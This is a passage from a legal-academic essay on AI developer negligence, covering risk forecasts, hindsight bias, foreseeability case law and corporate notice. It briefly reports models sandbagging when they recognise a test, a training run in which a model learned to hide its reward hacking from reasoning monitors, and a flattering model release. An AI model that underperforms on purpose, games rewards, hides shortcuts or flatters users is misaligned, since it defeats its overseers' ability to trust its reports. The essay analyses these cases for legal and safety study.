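Courts will rarely see forty comparable forecasts, because a developer releases only a few major models a year and changes the safeguards between them. If the developer writes "low" instead of a percentage, nobody can score the forecast afterwards. Some records are also hard to get. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a model card, another name for a system card, apparently breaking promises to governments. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, replied that the model had gone through pre-release testing. Records of that testing presumably existed, but outsiders could not check them.

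The bigger obstacle is that the most serious harms are rare. Alder put the probability of the hospital attack at 0.1%. If it had made forty such forecasts and every one was ten times too low, there would still be a 67% chance that none of the harms occurred. A court would need about four hundred 0.1% forecasts to test them as severely as the table tests 1% forecasts.

The patient's lawyers therefore have to examine more directly how Alder made its forecast, and they could start by comparing it with outside forecasts. If three independent groups looked at Alder's test results and put the risk between 0.8% and 2%, Alder would have to explain why its own figure was so much lower. It might have a good reason, such as an unpublished safeguard, but without one the gap suggests bias. If the forecasts agreed, Alder's could still be wrong, because outsiders can make the same mistake as the developer.

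Base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before, are useful where the past resembles the present. If attackers had broken the safeguards on each of Alder's last five models within six months, a forecast that assumed the new safeguards would last a year was implausible from the start. Base rates are less useful for forecasts about a capability that no earlier model had.

Earlier versions of the estimate may be the most revealing evidence. An honest estimate should not drift in a predictable direction, because a forecaster who expects to lower the number next week should lower it now. Suppose Alder's drafts gave 0.9% in January, 0.4% in February and 0.1% on the day before release. A strong filter added in February would explain the drop. But if nothing had changed except the time left before release, the drop would suggest that pressure to release had influenced the estimate.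 The same pattern before several releases would be even harder to explain innocently.

Lawyers will also ask who gained from a low risk estimate. That gain proves little on its own, because every developer gains from being able to release its model. The evidence of bias is stronger if the person who approved the final estimate would have lost a bonus had the release been delayed, and stronger still if that person also asked for the revisions.

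### How a process comes to err on the low side

Motivated optimism can bias a forecast without anyone lying. Suppose the true risk is 1% and Alder's analysts sincerely arrive at 0.1%, 0.5% or 2.4% equally often, so their average is correct. If managers send back every estimate above 0.2%, they will keep asking until they get 0.1%, and the forecast on file will always be ten times too low. Each analyst can still truthfully testify that nobody asked for a particular answer. To show the bias, a plaintiff would have to compare how many rounds of review the high and low estimates went through.

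Weak elicitation produces the same error at an earlier stage. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do in a test, for example by giving it suitable tools, enough time and repeated attempts. If testers do this badly, they will record that a model can't do something that it can. A model may also recognise that it is in a test and deliberately underperform. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on elicitation and on this second problem. A developer that never considered either problem would have trouble arguing in 2026 that they were unknown in the field.

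Shortened testing is especially misleading when a model needs a long time to succeed. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built to be hard to break into. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all twelve runs, in a median of 15.4 hours. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs that finished, but took a median of 42.6 hours. Testers who stopped each run after one day would have recorded GPT-6 Astra as failing most of the time. The median run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so under the Hand formula a developer facing a possible loss of millions would have little excuse for stopping early to save on usage costs.

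A company can also choose its thresholds late. Suppose Alder's model breaks into the simulated hospital in nine out of fifty attempts, or 18%, and the company decides only afterwards that extra safeguards will apply from 20%. If Alder was willing to set the threshold just above whatever the model scored, no result could have triggered the safeguards. A company sometimes has a legitimate reason to move a threshold, such as learning that the simulated hospital was far easier to attack than any real one. A court can compare the dates on successive versions of the safety framework with the date of the test result, and ask whether Alder ever lowered a threshold.

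The last common source of bias is a measure that stops tracking the danger. Google reported a clear example, involving reward hacking, when it released Gemini 4 Argon, a version of its main model, in October 2026. In reward hacking, a model in training gets a high score through a shortcut, such as tampering with the check on its answer, instead of doing the task. Developers often look for this by reading the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

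The model became less open about its shortcuts during training. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the accidental penalty, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

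A developer that judged the problem by the vocabulary alone would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half when it had risen. An estimate of the remaining hacking based on the starting ratio of words to hacks would have been too low by a factor of about three (1.26 divided by 0.39). The run was small, and Google did not use it in any released model, so nobody was exposed to the result. But a sincere team could easily make this kind of error, and a good process would catch it by checking one measure against another. OpenAI had a related problem with GPT-4o in 2025, when it released an excessively flattering version of the model after users scored it favourably.

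### Have forecasts of AI risk been too low?

Developers publish few forecasts that can be checked against outcomes, so most of the evidence concerns forecasts by outside experts with no product to release. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions. The institute asked them for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then how their answers would change if AI models acquired certain abilities.

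The median expert gave a baseline risk of 0.3% a year. That rose to 1.5% if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about working out why laboratory experiments have gone wrong. Most participants did not expect a model to do this until after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey.

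The study did not survey developers, so it provides only indirect evidence about them. It showed that the experts were wrong about when a model would pass a test, but their estimates of the chance of an epidemic in 2028 have not been scored. The experts also thought precautions could greatly reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%, but that fell to 0.4% if developers protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

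Forecasters had made a similar mistake before. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and it later scored the 38 questions that had been answered by mid-2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's report, found that participants underestimated how well language models would do on three standard tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts. The superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, says they had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the AI results that occurred, compared with 24.6% for the experts. These averages exaggerate the problem somewhat because they leave out anything that forecasters expected and that did not happen, and even a calibrated forecaster looks too cautious when scored only on events that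 happened.

Alder would argue that these studies help its defence, because careful people with nothing to gain also underestimated AI, so a low forecast is not a sign of carelessness. The patient's lawyers would reply that once the pattern is public, a reasonable forecaster corrects for it by raising their estimates. The patient has the stronger argument for forecasts made after 2025, at least for forecasts of what models can do in tests.

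The evidence on real-world harm points the other way. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use mid-2025 language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) asked 77 forecasters to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

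| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant, so the models gave no measurable help. The people who knew most about viruses made the largest errors, overestimating the risk. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, while nine raised it.

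These findings are compatible with the earlier ones, because forecasters underestimated the models on written tests but overestimated the novices who would have to use them in a laboratory. A forecast of harm has to combine model ability, novice ability and the number of people who will try, so errors in opposite directions may partly cancel. An expert witness who says that "AI forecasts run low" should therefore specify which part of the forecast is low. The trial is also dated, because it used models from mid-2025, which were much weaker than those of late 2026. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found the research on this danger immature and often speculative, and a single trial with low success rates in both groups does not settle how serious the danger is.

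Developers have sometimes erred towards caution. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for about nine months because it feared misuse, then reported that it had found no strong evidence of any. OpenAI probably overstated the danger, although the delay may have prevented some misuse. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, it had not yet determined whether the model could significantly help people with few resources acquire weapons of mass destruction. According to The Decoder, Google put precautionary measures in place while it was still evaluating the risk. Acting on an unconfirmed warning is roughly what the Hand formula calls for when the possible loss is enormous.

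OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical", at launch, and AISI's tests then supported that rating. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that its new safeguards refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A plaintiff who claims that every developer systematically plays down its risks would have to address this evidence, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI's forecasts are accurate in general.

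### How quickly a forecast goes out of date

A forecast can be sound when a team writes it and badly wrong a few months later. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, and the next-best model averaged only sixteen steps. Someone reading those results that spring could reasonably have thought that well-defended networks would be safe from unaided models for some time.

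AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." His staff test these models professionally, have early access to them and gain nothing from a low estimate, yet they were surprised. The results do not show what an ordinary customer could have done, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

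Other measurements changed at a similar speed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security-testing company Irregular, compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, although neither model solved any in the top category. According to gentic.news, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for AI cyber capability from eight months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026. Capability would grow almost threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one, so a company that planned with the old estimate would be too low by about half by the end of the year.

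Suppose Alder released its model in April and the attack came in November. The model's abilities might not have changed in those seven months, but attackers would have had time to learn how to use it and could combine it with newer tools. The jury should not condemn the April forecast because of what AISI learned in December, but Alder also cannot defend its inaction in October by saying that the number was reasonable in April. A one-year forecast in a field that moves this fast needs a set date for redoing it. If Alder set no such date, a court could identify that flaw in the process without any statistics.

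### What happens when jurors know the outcome

Jurors in Alder's case will learn about the attack before they consider the forecast. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975) showed how much knowing an outcome can distort a judgement of how likely it was. He gave people a passage about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely various endings had been. Readers who weren't told the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. Fischhoff told other groups that the war had ended differently, and each group rated the ending it was told as more likely than the uninformed readers did. The effect remained even when he asked people to answer as if they didn't know the ending.

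Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the same bias on a question of negligence, using a simplified version of a real case about a flood on the Buffalo River. Participants watched a slide show about whether a city needed to pay tenders to look after a drawbridge during the winter. One group decided in advance. Two other groups acted as jurors after an ice flow had destroyed the bridge, and decided whether the city should have hired the tenders. All three groups heard the same expert testimony. One group of jurors also saw a judge at the end, who warned them that it is hard to estimate how likely an event was once you know it has happened (*When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, 2023).

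Of the people deciding in advance, 24% thought the city should hire the tenders, compared with 56.9% of those deciding after the accident. The participants watched a slide show and answered individually, whereas a real jury would hear far more evidence and discuss it. But the experiment closely resembles Alder's case, because the city's decision also depended on whether the risk of an unlikely disaster justified the cost of a precaution.

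Jurors are not always wrong to change their estimate after hearing the outcome. The article *Hindsight Evidence* argues that an outcome can be real evidence about the earlier risk, and that courts have treated it inconsistently. Suppose a juror starts with a 90% belief that the true risk of a hospital attack was 0.1%, as Alder said, and a 10% belief that it was 1%. The attack was ten times as likely in the second case. By Bayes' rule, the juror should now give that case

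(10% × 1%) / (10% × 1% + 90% × 0.1%) ≈ 53%

which is just over half. The outcome has moved the juror a long way, and quite properly. But it has moved the juror's belief about the true risk, and negligence depends on what a reasonable developer would have estimated beforehand. If no test available in April could have distinguished 0.1% from 1%, the attack in November does not make Alder's forecast careless. The bias consists of skipping this step and assuming that Alder could have seen what is now obvious.

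### What courts can do about hindsight

The simplest remedy is for the judge to warn the jury about hindsight bias. Schachtman Law's *Hindsight Bias* notes that in patent cases, where old inventions tend to look obvious, the US Supreme Court has told factfinders to be aware of the bias and cautious about arguments that rely on it. Warnings are easy to give and do no harm, but the judge's warning in Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment made no significant difference to the verdicts, which suggests that they do little good. A more specific instruction might work better, such as asking jurors to list the reasons a careful person had in April for thinking an attack unlikely.

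Schachtman Law points out that the law often gives lawyers a strong presumption that they acted reasonably, and complains that doctors and manufacturers get no equivalent. Such a presumption would protect Alder from being judged in hindsight, but it would also protect a developer with a rigged process just as well, unless the plaintiff could rebut it with evidence like the rejected estimates.

Judges can also split a trial, so that the jury decides whether the defendant was careless before it hears about the injury. In principle this suits the breach question, because the jury has to weigh all of Alder's risks together. But jurors will still know that somebody is suing over something. A judge could make the harm harder to guess by presenting the hospital forecast among several others, though that would be difficult if the attack had been in the news. Splitting the trial would also prevent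 the patient from showing the jury how the attack worked when it decides breach, and this may be her best evidence of what the safeguards lacked. The parties would often have to pay for some witnesses to appear twice.

The most reliable protection against hindsight bias is to use documents written before the harm. A dated red-team report shows what the testers tried and found, and knowledge of a later attack can't have influenced it. This gives careful developers a good reason to write their reasoning down. But Alder wrote the documents, and if its managers kept only the low estimates, a jury that relies on the file will avoid hindsight bias and repeat Alder's forecast bias instead.

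A jury's overestimate of the risk does not offset a developer's underestimate, because the Hand formula already replaces the developer's estimate with a reasonable one. Suppose that jurors who know about an attack triple their estimate of the risk, and that the break-even probability is still 0.4%. If a company's reasonable forecast was 1%, jurors will put the risk at 3%, and the company will lose a case it should have lost anyway. If a careful company's reasonable forecast was 0.2%, jurors will put the risk at 0.6%, and the company will lose a case it should have won. The two errors also affect different people, because a biased forecast leaves safeguards out of every model that depends on it, including models that never lead to a lawsuit.

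A court can try to control both errors at once by having outside forecasters repeat the forecast. Either side could give them the raw test results available in April, withhold Alder's conclusion and what happened in November, and ask for an estimate. Estimates near 0.1% would support Alder's claim that it was unlucky, while estimates clustered around 1% would suggest that something in its process had pushed the number down. The forecasters would need to be unaware of the attack, and they could work only from the tests Alder chose to run.

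## How closely must the harm match what could be foreseen?

Harms seldom happen exactly as anyone predicted. Negligence law requires the type of harm to be foreseeable, but usually not its severity or the way it comes about. This rule is hard to apply because lawyers can describe almost any event broadly enough to make it look predictable, or narrowly enough to make it look like a freak accident. This difficulty is known as the level-of-generality problem.

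Suppose a chatbot and a depressed user spend four months writing a detective story together. The chatbot's detective begins to praise suicide, and the user kills himself. His family's lawyers would describe the risk as "the model may encourage self-harm", which every developer knows about. The developer's lawyers would say nobody could have predicted that a fictional detective would praise suicide after thousands of messages, when the safeguards had worked in ordinary conversations. Both descriptions are accurate, and the case may depend on which one the court adopts.

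Each added detail makes an event less probable. Alder's 0.1% forecast covered any attack that injures a hospital patient. Suppose one such attack in twenty would disable the bedside monitors, and one in fifty of those would go unnoticed for long enough to cause brain damage. The probability of that exact sequence is

0.1% × 1/20 × 1/50 = 0.0001%

or one in a million. Alder could make any injury look this unlikely by adding details, but its own forecast was about hospital attacks in general, so it would have trouble persuading a jury that only the exact sequence counts.

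The same problem can distort a forecast before anything goes wrong. Suppose Alder's $2 million filter would prevent ten different kinds of attack, each with a 0.1% probability and a $500 million loss. Each kind has an expected loss of only $0.5 million, so the filter looks too expensive when compared with any one of them. Together the ten have an expected loss of $5 million, so leaving out the filter is negligent. A developer that divides its risks into small enough categories can justify skipping almost any safeguard.

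### Type, manner and extent

The leading case on type of harm is *The Wagon Mound* (1961). In 1951 the ship *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil drifted to a wharf where welders were repairing another ship. The oil later caught fire, apparently after molten metal fell on floating cotton waste, and the wharf burned. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf, but could not reasonably have known that it would burn on water. The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that they were not liable for the fire, rejecting an older rule that made careless defendants pay for every direct consequence.

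The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire also sued, and they won in 1966. On the evidence in their case, the Privy Council concluded that a competent ship's engineer would have known of a small but real risk of fire. Stopping the spill would have cost nothing, so there was no excuse for ignoring even a small risk. In the first case, the wharf's owner could not easily argue that fire was foreseeable, because that would have meant its own welders were careless to keep working, and under the law at the time their carelessness would have defeated its claim.

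A harm can therefore be both improbable and foreseeable, which is why Alder's 0.1% helps it on breach but not on proximate cause.

*Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963) settled that the manner of the harm matters less than the kind of harm. Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, covered by a tent and surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy took a lamp inside and it fell down the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, burning him badly. The workers could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp, but not that a lamp would explode. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because the lamp was a known source of danger and burns were the kind of injury to expect from it.

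A year later the English Court of Appeal drew the line more narrowly. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, a cover slid into a vat of extremely hot liquid. Someone might have foreseen a splash, but nobody was splashed. A minute or two later the cover broke down chemically and the liquid erupted over a worker standing nearby. He lost because the court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash. Yet, like the boy in *Hughes*, he was burned by a known source of danger. The boy would have lost too if the judges in his case had separated explosions from ordinary fires in the same way.

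Whether the extent of the harm was foreseeable matters least. If Alder could foresee minor injuries to patients, it must pay for a patient's brain damage, even if that patient was unusually vulnerable. Foreseeable severity still matters when a court decides whether Alder breached its duty of care, because it is part of L in the Hand formula.

The American version, section 29 of the third Restatement, limits liability to "harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". The example of the dropped gun illustrates this rule. The drafters accepted that no rule can settle how generally to describe a risk, and left close cases to the jury's common sense. Abungu writes that an unexpected chain of events can defeat a claim at this stage, but in one case he cites, the court found the injury foreseeable. After a collision, a railway engine ran around a circular track and struck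 a passenger in a second crash.

One sensible way to decide how specifically to describe the foreseeable harm is to include only the details that would have affected the choice of precaution. "The model might hurt someone" is too vague to suggest a precaution. "The model might praise suicide during long role-play" suggests testing long conversations and interrupting dangerous ones. Those precautions would be the same whether the model was playing a detective or a pirate, so the developer should not escape liability just because it didn't predict which character the model would play.

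### The argument that developers chose unpredictability

Abungu wants courts to relax the foreseeability requirement when an AI agent injures someone and the victim sues its developer. He limits the proposal to personal injury and to agents that carry out tasks of many steps with little or no human supervision. His argument has five steps:

1. Engineers define a system by what goes in and what should come out, and leave other matters outside the definition. These are abstraction choices.
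2. AI developers choose large neural networks because they perform better than models that people can follow, such as simple decision trees. They also choose to give an agent a goal and let it work out its own methods.
3. An agent's opacity and unpredictability therefore result from its developer's choices.
4. A developer should not escape liability because of unpredictability that it chose to create, especially when someone has suffered personal injury, which tort law treats as more serious than financial loss.
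5. Courts should therefore relax foreseeability rules that stand in the victim's way.

He illustrates the first step with a coffee machine. Its designer treats water and beans as inputs and coffee as the output, and so decides, perhaps without realizing it, to leave out where the beans come from.

One objection to the third step is that such complex systems are inherently unpredictable. Abungu replies that developers could reduce the unpredictability if they made it a higher priority. That is probably true, but a decision tree can't write software or hold a conversation, so for many products developers must choose between an opaque model and no product. They are still responsible for that choice. A company that sells an agent it can't fully predict knows that the agent will sometimes do something unexpected, and it has to plan for that.

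The last step needs more support. Abungu points to cases in which courts shifted the burden of proof because the defendant's own conduct had made proof difficult. In one, *Summers v. Tice* (California, 1948), two hunters fired towards a third, who couldn't prove whose shot had hit his eye. The court made each of the two prove that the shot wasn't his. But both had already been found careless, and the missing proof concerned causation. At the duty stage, nobody has yet shown that the AI developer did anything careless.

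His proposal is modest enough to hold up despite this weakness, because it affects only whether a case gets past the judge. Courts in states such as Oregon already presume that a duty exists, and he would not change their approach. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska also start with a presumption but let policy reasons override it, and he would limit those to extraordinary reasons, such as national security. He would change the law most in states such as New York, where he says judges look closely at the facts of each case before finding a duty. Judges there would instead treat one broad category of harm as foreseeable: any personal injury resulting from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of the developer's agent. (Misalignment means that an agent pursues something its developer or user did not intend.) Juries would still examine the particular facts when they decide breach and proximate cause.

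### Other ways to deal with unpredictable behaviour

Weil makes a similar proposal for proximate cause. As Abungu reports it, Weil would hold a developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even when the specific injury was a surprise. This would help a victim whose case reaches the jury, but not one whose case a judge has dismissed for lack of duty. Weil does not think this change would be enough on its own. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of his article, lists the need to prove negligence as one of two main ways current law falls short.

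Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks the existing rule works, because negligence requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable. He focuses mainly on deployers, the people and organisations that use an agent, such as a doctor who relies on one to read scans. The doctor can't predict which scan the agent will misread, but can predict that it will misread some and that patients may suffer. Herbosch treats relying on the agent like taking any other risk, and asks whether it was reasonable.

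Herbosch's argument depends on AI systems being limited to specific tasks with dangers that are easy to identify. He accepts that future systems might behave so unexpectedly that even the category of harm would be unpredictable. Leading developers in 2026 already sell models that do far more than one task. Ramakrishnan points out that the developer of a narrow model has to think only about that model's field, while the possible misuses of a general-purpose model are so varied that they are much harder to foresee. Herbosch's reasoning therefore fits a hospital that uses an agent for one job better than it fits the company that built the underlying model. Even so, most injuries from general-purpose models will probably fall into familiar categories, such as cyberattacks, bad medical advice and encouragement of suicide.

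Rane's premise in *The Foreseeability Paradox* is that people are bad at guessing how an AI system will fail, because they expect a system that talks like a person to reason like one. She describes an image classifier that seemed to recognise wolves but had learned to recognise snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. An ordinary user would not have guessed this, but researchers found it when they examined what the classifier was relying on. Rane concludes that whether AI harm is foreseeable depends largely on how diligently the developer investigates its own system, which leads to the paradox that the companies best placed to foresee harm have the least incentive to try.

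Rane wants courts to presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and that AI should not be used where its decisions could seriously hurt people. A developer could rebut these presumptions with published behavioural tests, independent testing across the ways people actually use the system, and data that others can check. The second presumption is very broad because it would cover medicine and driving even where an AI system is safer than a person. She also says that the main developers publish no testing of how their models could go wrong, which overlooks their system cards.

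Her central claim is sound and needs little change in the law. Constructive knowledge already includes what a reasonable investigation would have revealed, so a developer that never looked for the snow problem can't call it unforeseeable. But if careful testing would also have missed the failure, the developer's lack of testing doesn't make that failure foreseeable.

### Do broad categories make everything foreseeable?

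The main objection to all these proposals is that any harm counts as foreseeable if the category of harm is broad enough. Every developer knows that its agent might malfunction and that malfunctions can injure people. If that knowledge is enough, foreseeability no longer distinguishes careless developers from unlucky ones.

In Abungu's first example, a hospital uses an agent to schedule treatment and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly gives a cardiac patient low priority, and the patient dies. Under the fact-specific approach, the developer would argue that the error arose from an unexpected interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and a judge might dismiss the case. Under Abungu's approach, the family would get past the duty stage because the death resulted from a malfunction.

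The objection is weak here. A scheduling agent decides who goes first, so putting an urgent patient too low in the queue is the most obvious mistake it could make. The family could describe the risk that specifically and still show it was foreseeable. They would then have to prove breach, perhaps by showing that the developer never tested the agent on urgent cases or should have required a doctor to approve any delay to heart surgery.

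His second example is an agent that controls home appliances. It turns on an electric stove while the resident is asleep, something nearby catches fire, and the resident suffers burns and smoke inhalation. If the developer designed the agent to control stoves, this case is close to *Hughes*. A stove is a known source of danger, and it doesn't matter that nobody predicted why the agent would turn it on. If the resident connected the stove to a general-purpose agent through another company's software, the developer has a better argument. It may never have considered stoves, though it could have considered that users would connect the agent to things that can hurt them.

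The stove example becomes a harder test if nothing catches fire. Suppose the stove beeps instead, and the resident gets up to investigate, trips over the dog and breaks a hip. This is still a personal injury resulting from a malfunction, so it falls within Abungu's category. Under section 29 the claim should probably fail, because the reason to take care with an unattended stove is the risk of fire, which had nothing to do with the fall.

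The objection is therefore right about the duty stage, where the category would exclude almost no physical injuries, but wrong about negligence as a whole. Under the proposal, developers would lose an early chance to have weak cases dismissed. They would have to hand over documents, pay experts and perhaps settle claims they would have won. A judge could still dismiss a case if no reasonable jury could find a breach, but often only after the parties had exchanged evidence. This burden on developers seems acceptable for serious injuries, provided that judges do dismiss the weak cases at that point. Statutes that name particular harms may also reduce disputes over how to describe those harms.

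### When someone deliberately misuses the model

A criminal's decision to attack the hospital further complicates Alder's case. Courts once held almost automatically that someone else's deliberate crime relieved the defendant of responsibility, but the third Restatement does not follow that approach. Under section 19, conduct can be negligent because it foreseeably gives someone else an opportunity to behave badly. Under section 34, which applies the test from section 29, the defendant is liable if the harm came from the risks that made its conduct negligent, even if another person's act also caused the harm.

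A landlord who ignores a broken lock on a block of flats can be liable when an intruder attacks a tenant, because the lock is meant to keep intruders out. If a builder leaves a hole in the pavement without a barrier and a man pushes his enemy into it, the builder has a much better argument that the crime was outside the risk he had to guard against, because a barrier is meant to stop people from falling in by accident.

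Alder is in the landlord's position because its filter was meant to stop attackers. Once a jury finds that leaving out the filter was negligent, Alder can't escape liability by arguing that an attacker caused the harm. The forecast that such attacks are rare already reduced P at the breach stage.

Even at the breach stage, a risk that is rare per user can be substantial in total. Suppose only one user in ten million will try to use Alder's model for a serious attack. With 200 million users, that is about twenty attempts. Managers may misjudge the total risk even if the per-user forecast is accurate.

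English law is more favourable to defendants. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped while their guards slept, then damaged a yacht. Lord Reid wrote that a person's intervening act breaks the chain of causation unless it was at least "very likely to happen". The Home Office still lost this stage of the case, because the boys were on an island and taking a boat was the obvious way to escape. An English judge who followed Lord Reid's wording could treat a well-founded forecast of 0.1% as a strong defence. However, other judges have criticised the wording, and a developer that supplies the criminal's tool may be in a worse position than a careless guard.

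American judges can also protect defendants at the duty stage. Section 19's drafters noted that shops selling cars or guns can foresee that some customers will misuse them, but thought judges should consider public policy before letting juries decide such claims. Courts have held, for example, that car dealers need not check whether customers have driving licences. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches coding so well that a novice learns to break into a crypto wallet. He finds it implausible that the developer should be liable simply for releasing the model, but he also finds it indefensible that developers should never be liable for misuse. He leaves open how far their liability should extend.

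The tutor provides an ordinary skill with many legitimate uses, while Alder left out a safeguard aimed at a specific danger. A low forecast of misuse helps the developer most in cases like the tutor's, because it supports the argument that release was normal commercial conduct. It helps less if the developer and its critics have publicly warned about the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect such warnings to support a finding that serious misuse was foreseeable.

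### Duties to an identifiable victim

Sometimes a developer learns that a particular user may hurt a particular person. The main precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a psychologist at a university hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman or her family, and two months later he killed her.

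People normally have no duty to control someone else's behavior or to warn a stranger about that person. The California Supreme Court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. Therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they determine, or under the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence. The court decided only that the victim's parents could pursue their claim against the therapists, although Rane writes that the medical providers were held liable.

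The therapists argued that nobody can reliably predict violence. The court replied that they needed only the ordinary skill of their profession, and that "proof, aided by hindsight, that he or she judged wrongly is insufficient" to establish negligence. A careful forecast that turns out wrong is therefore a defence to a *Tarasoff* claim, as it is to an ordinary negligence claim.

Alder's patient doesn't need to rely on *Tarasoff*, because Alder helped create the danger by releasing the model that the attacker used. *Tarasoff* matters more when a user tells a chatbot about a planned attack but gets no help from it. The developer would argue that it was only a bystander, and the victim would have to show that the developer's relationship with the user resembled a therapist's. Lawsuits over shootings have begun to raise this issue.

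The victim must usually also be identifiable. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a boy who had said he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The same California court found no duty to warn, because he had not threatened a particular child. A forecast that one hospital somewhere may suffer an attack does not identify a victim, so it could not create a *Tarasoff* duty by itself, however high the percentage.

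A low forecast about users in general also can't excuse a developer that has learned something alarming about one of them. Suppose Alder correctly estimates that one user in a million will seriously injure someone. One user then names a former colleague, describes a plan to attack him and says he has bought a weapon. If such messages are ten thousand times as common among users who later seriously injure someone as among those who don't, this user's chance of doing so rises from one in a million to about 1%. If a *Tarasoff* duty applies, Alder has to respond to that 1% risk.

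## When do warnings and red-team reports count as notice?

Notice is information that reached the defendant and would alert a reasonable person to a risk, whether or not the defendant believed it. Under the commercial-law definition in the Maine Legislature's *MRS Title 11, §1-1202. Notice; Knowledge*, a person has notice of a fact if the circumstances he knew about gave him reason to know it, even if nobody told him. Courts use the word in much the same way in negligence cases.

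When the defendant is a company, a court also has to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. If a user tells Alder's model about a plan to attack a former colleague, the only person who reads the message may be a contractor reviewing flagged conversations. A red-team report may reach the head of safety but not the vice-president who approves the release.

### How a company comes to know something

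Under the rule of imputation, the law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, explains that the information must matter to the employee's duties, but the employee need not have passed it on. In her hypothetical example, an agent selling a painting for its owner tells the buyer that it is a Vermeer, although he knows it is a forgery. The owner thinks it is genuine, but the buyer can still sue her for fraud because the law treats her as knowing what the agent knew.

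DeMott justifies imputation, which may seem hard on Isabella, by arguing that agents often keep bad news to themselves because they think the person they work for would rather not hear it. An outsider could seldom prove such an understanding between the two, and imputation makes that proof unnecessary. A tester at Alder who has watched managers send back every high estimate may stop reporting the attacks that worked, but Alder would still have notice of them.

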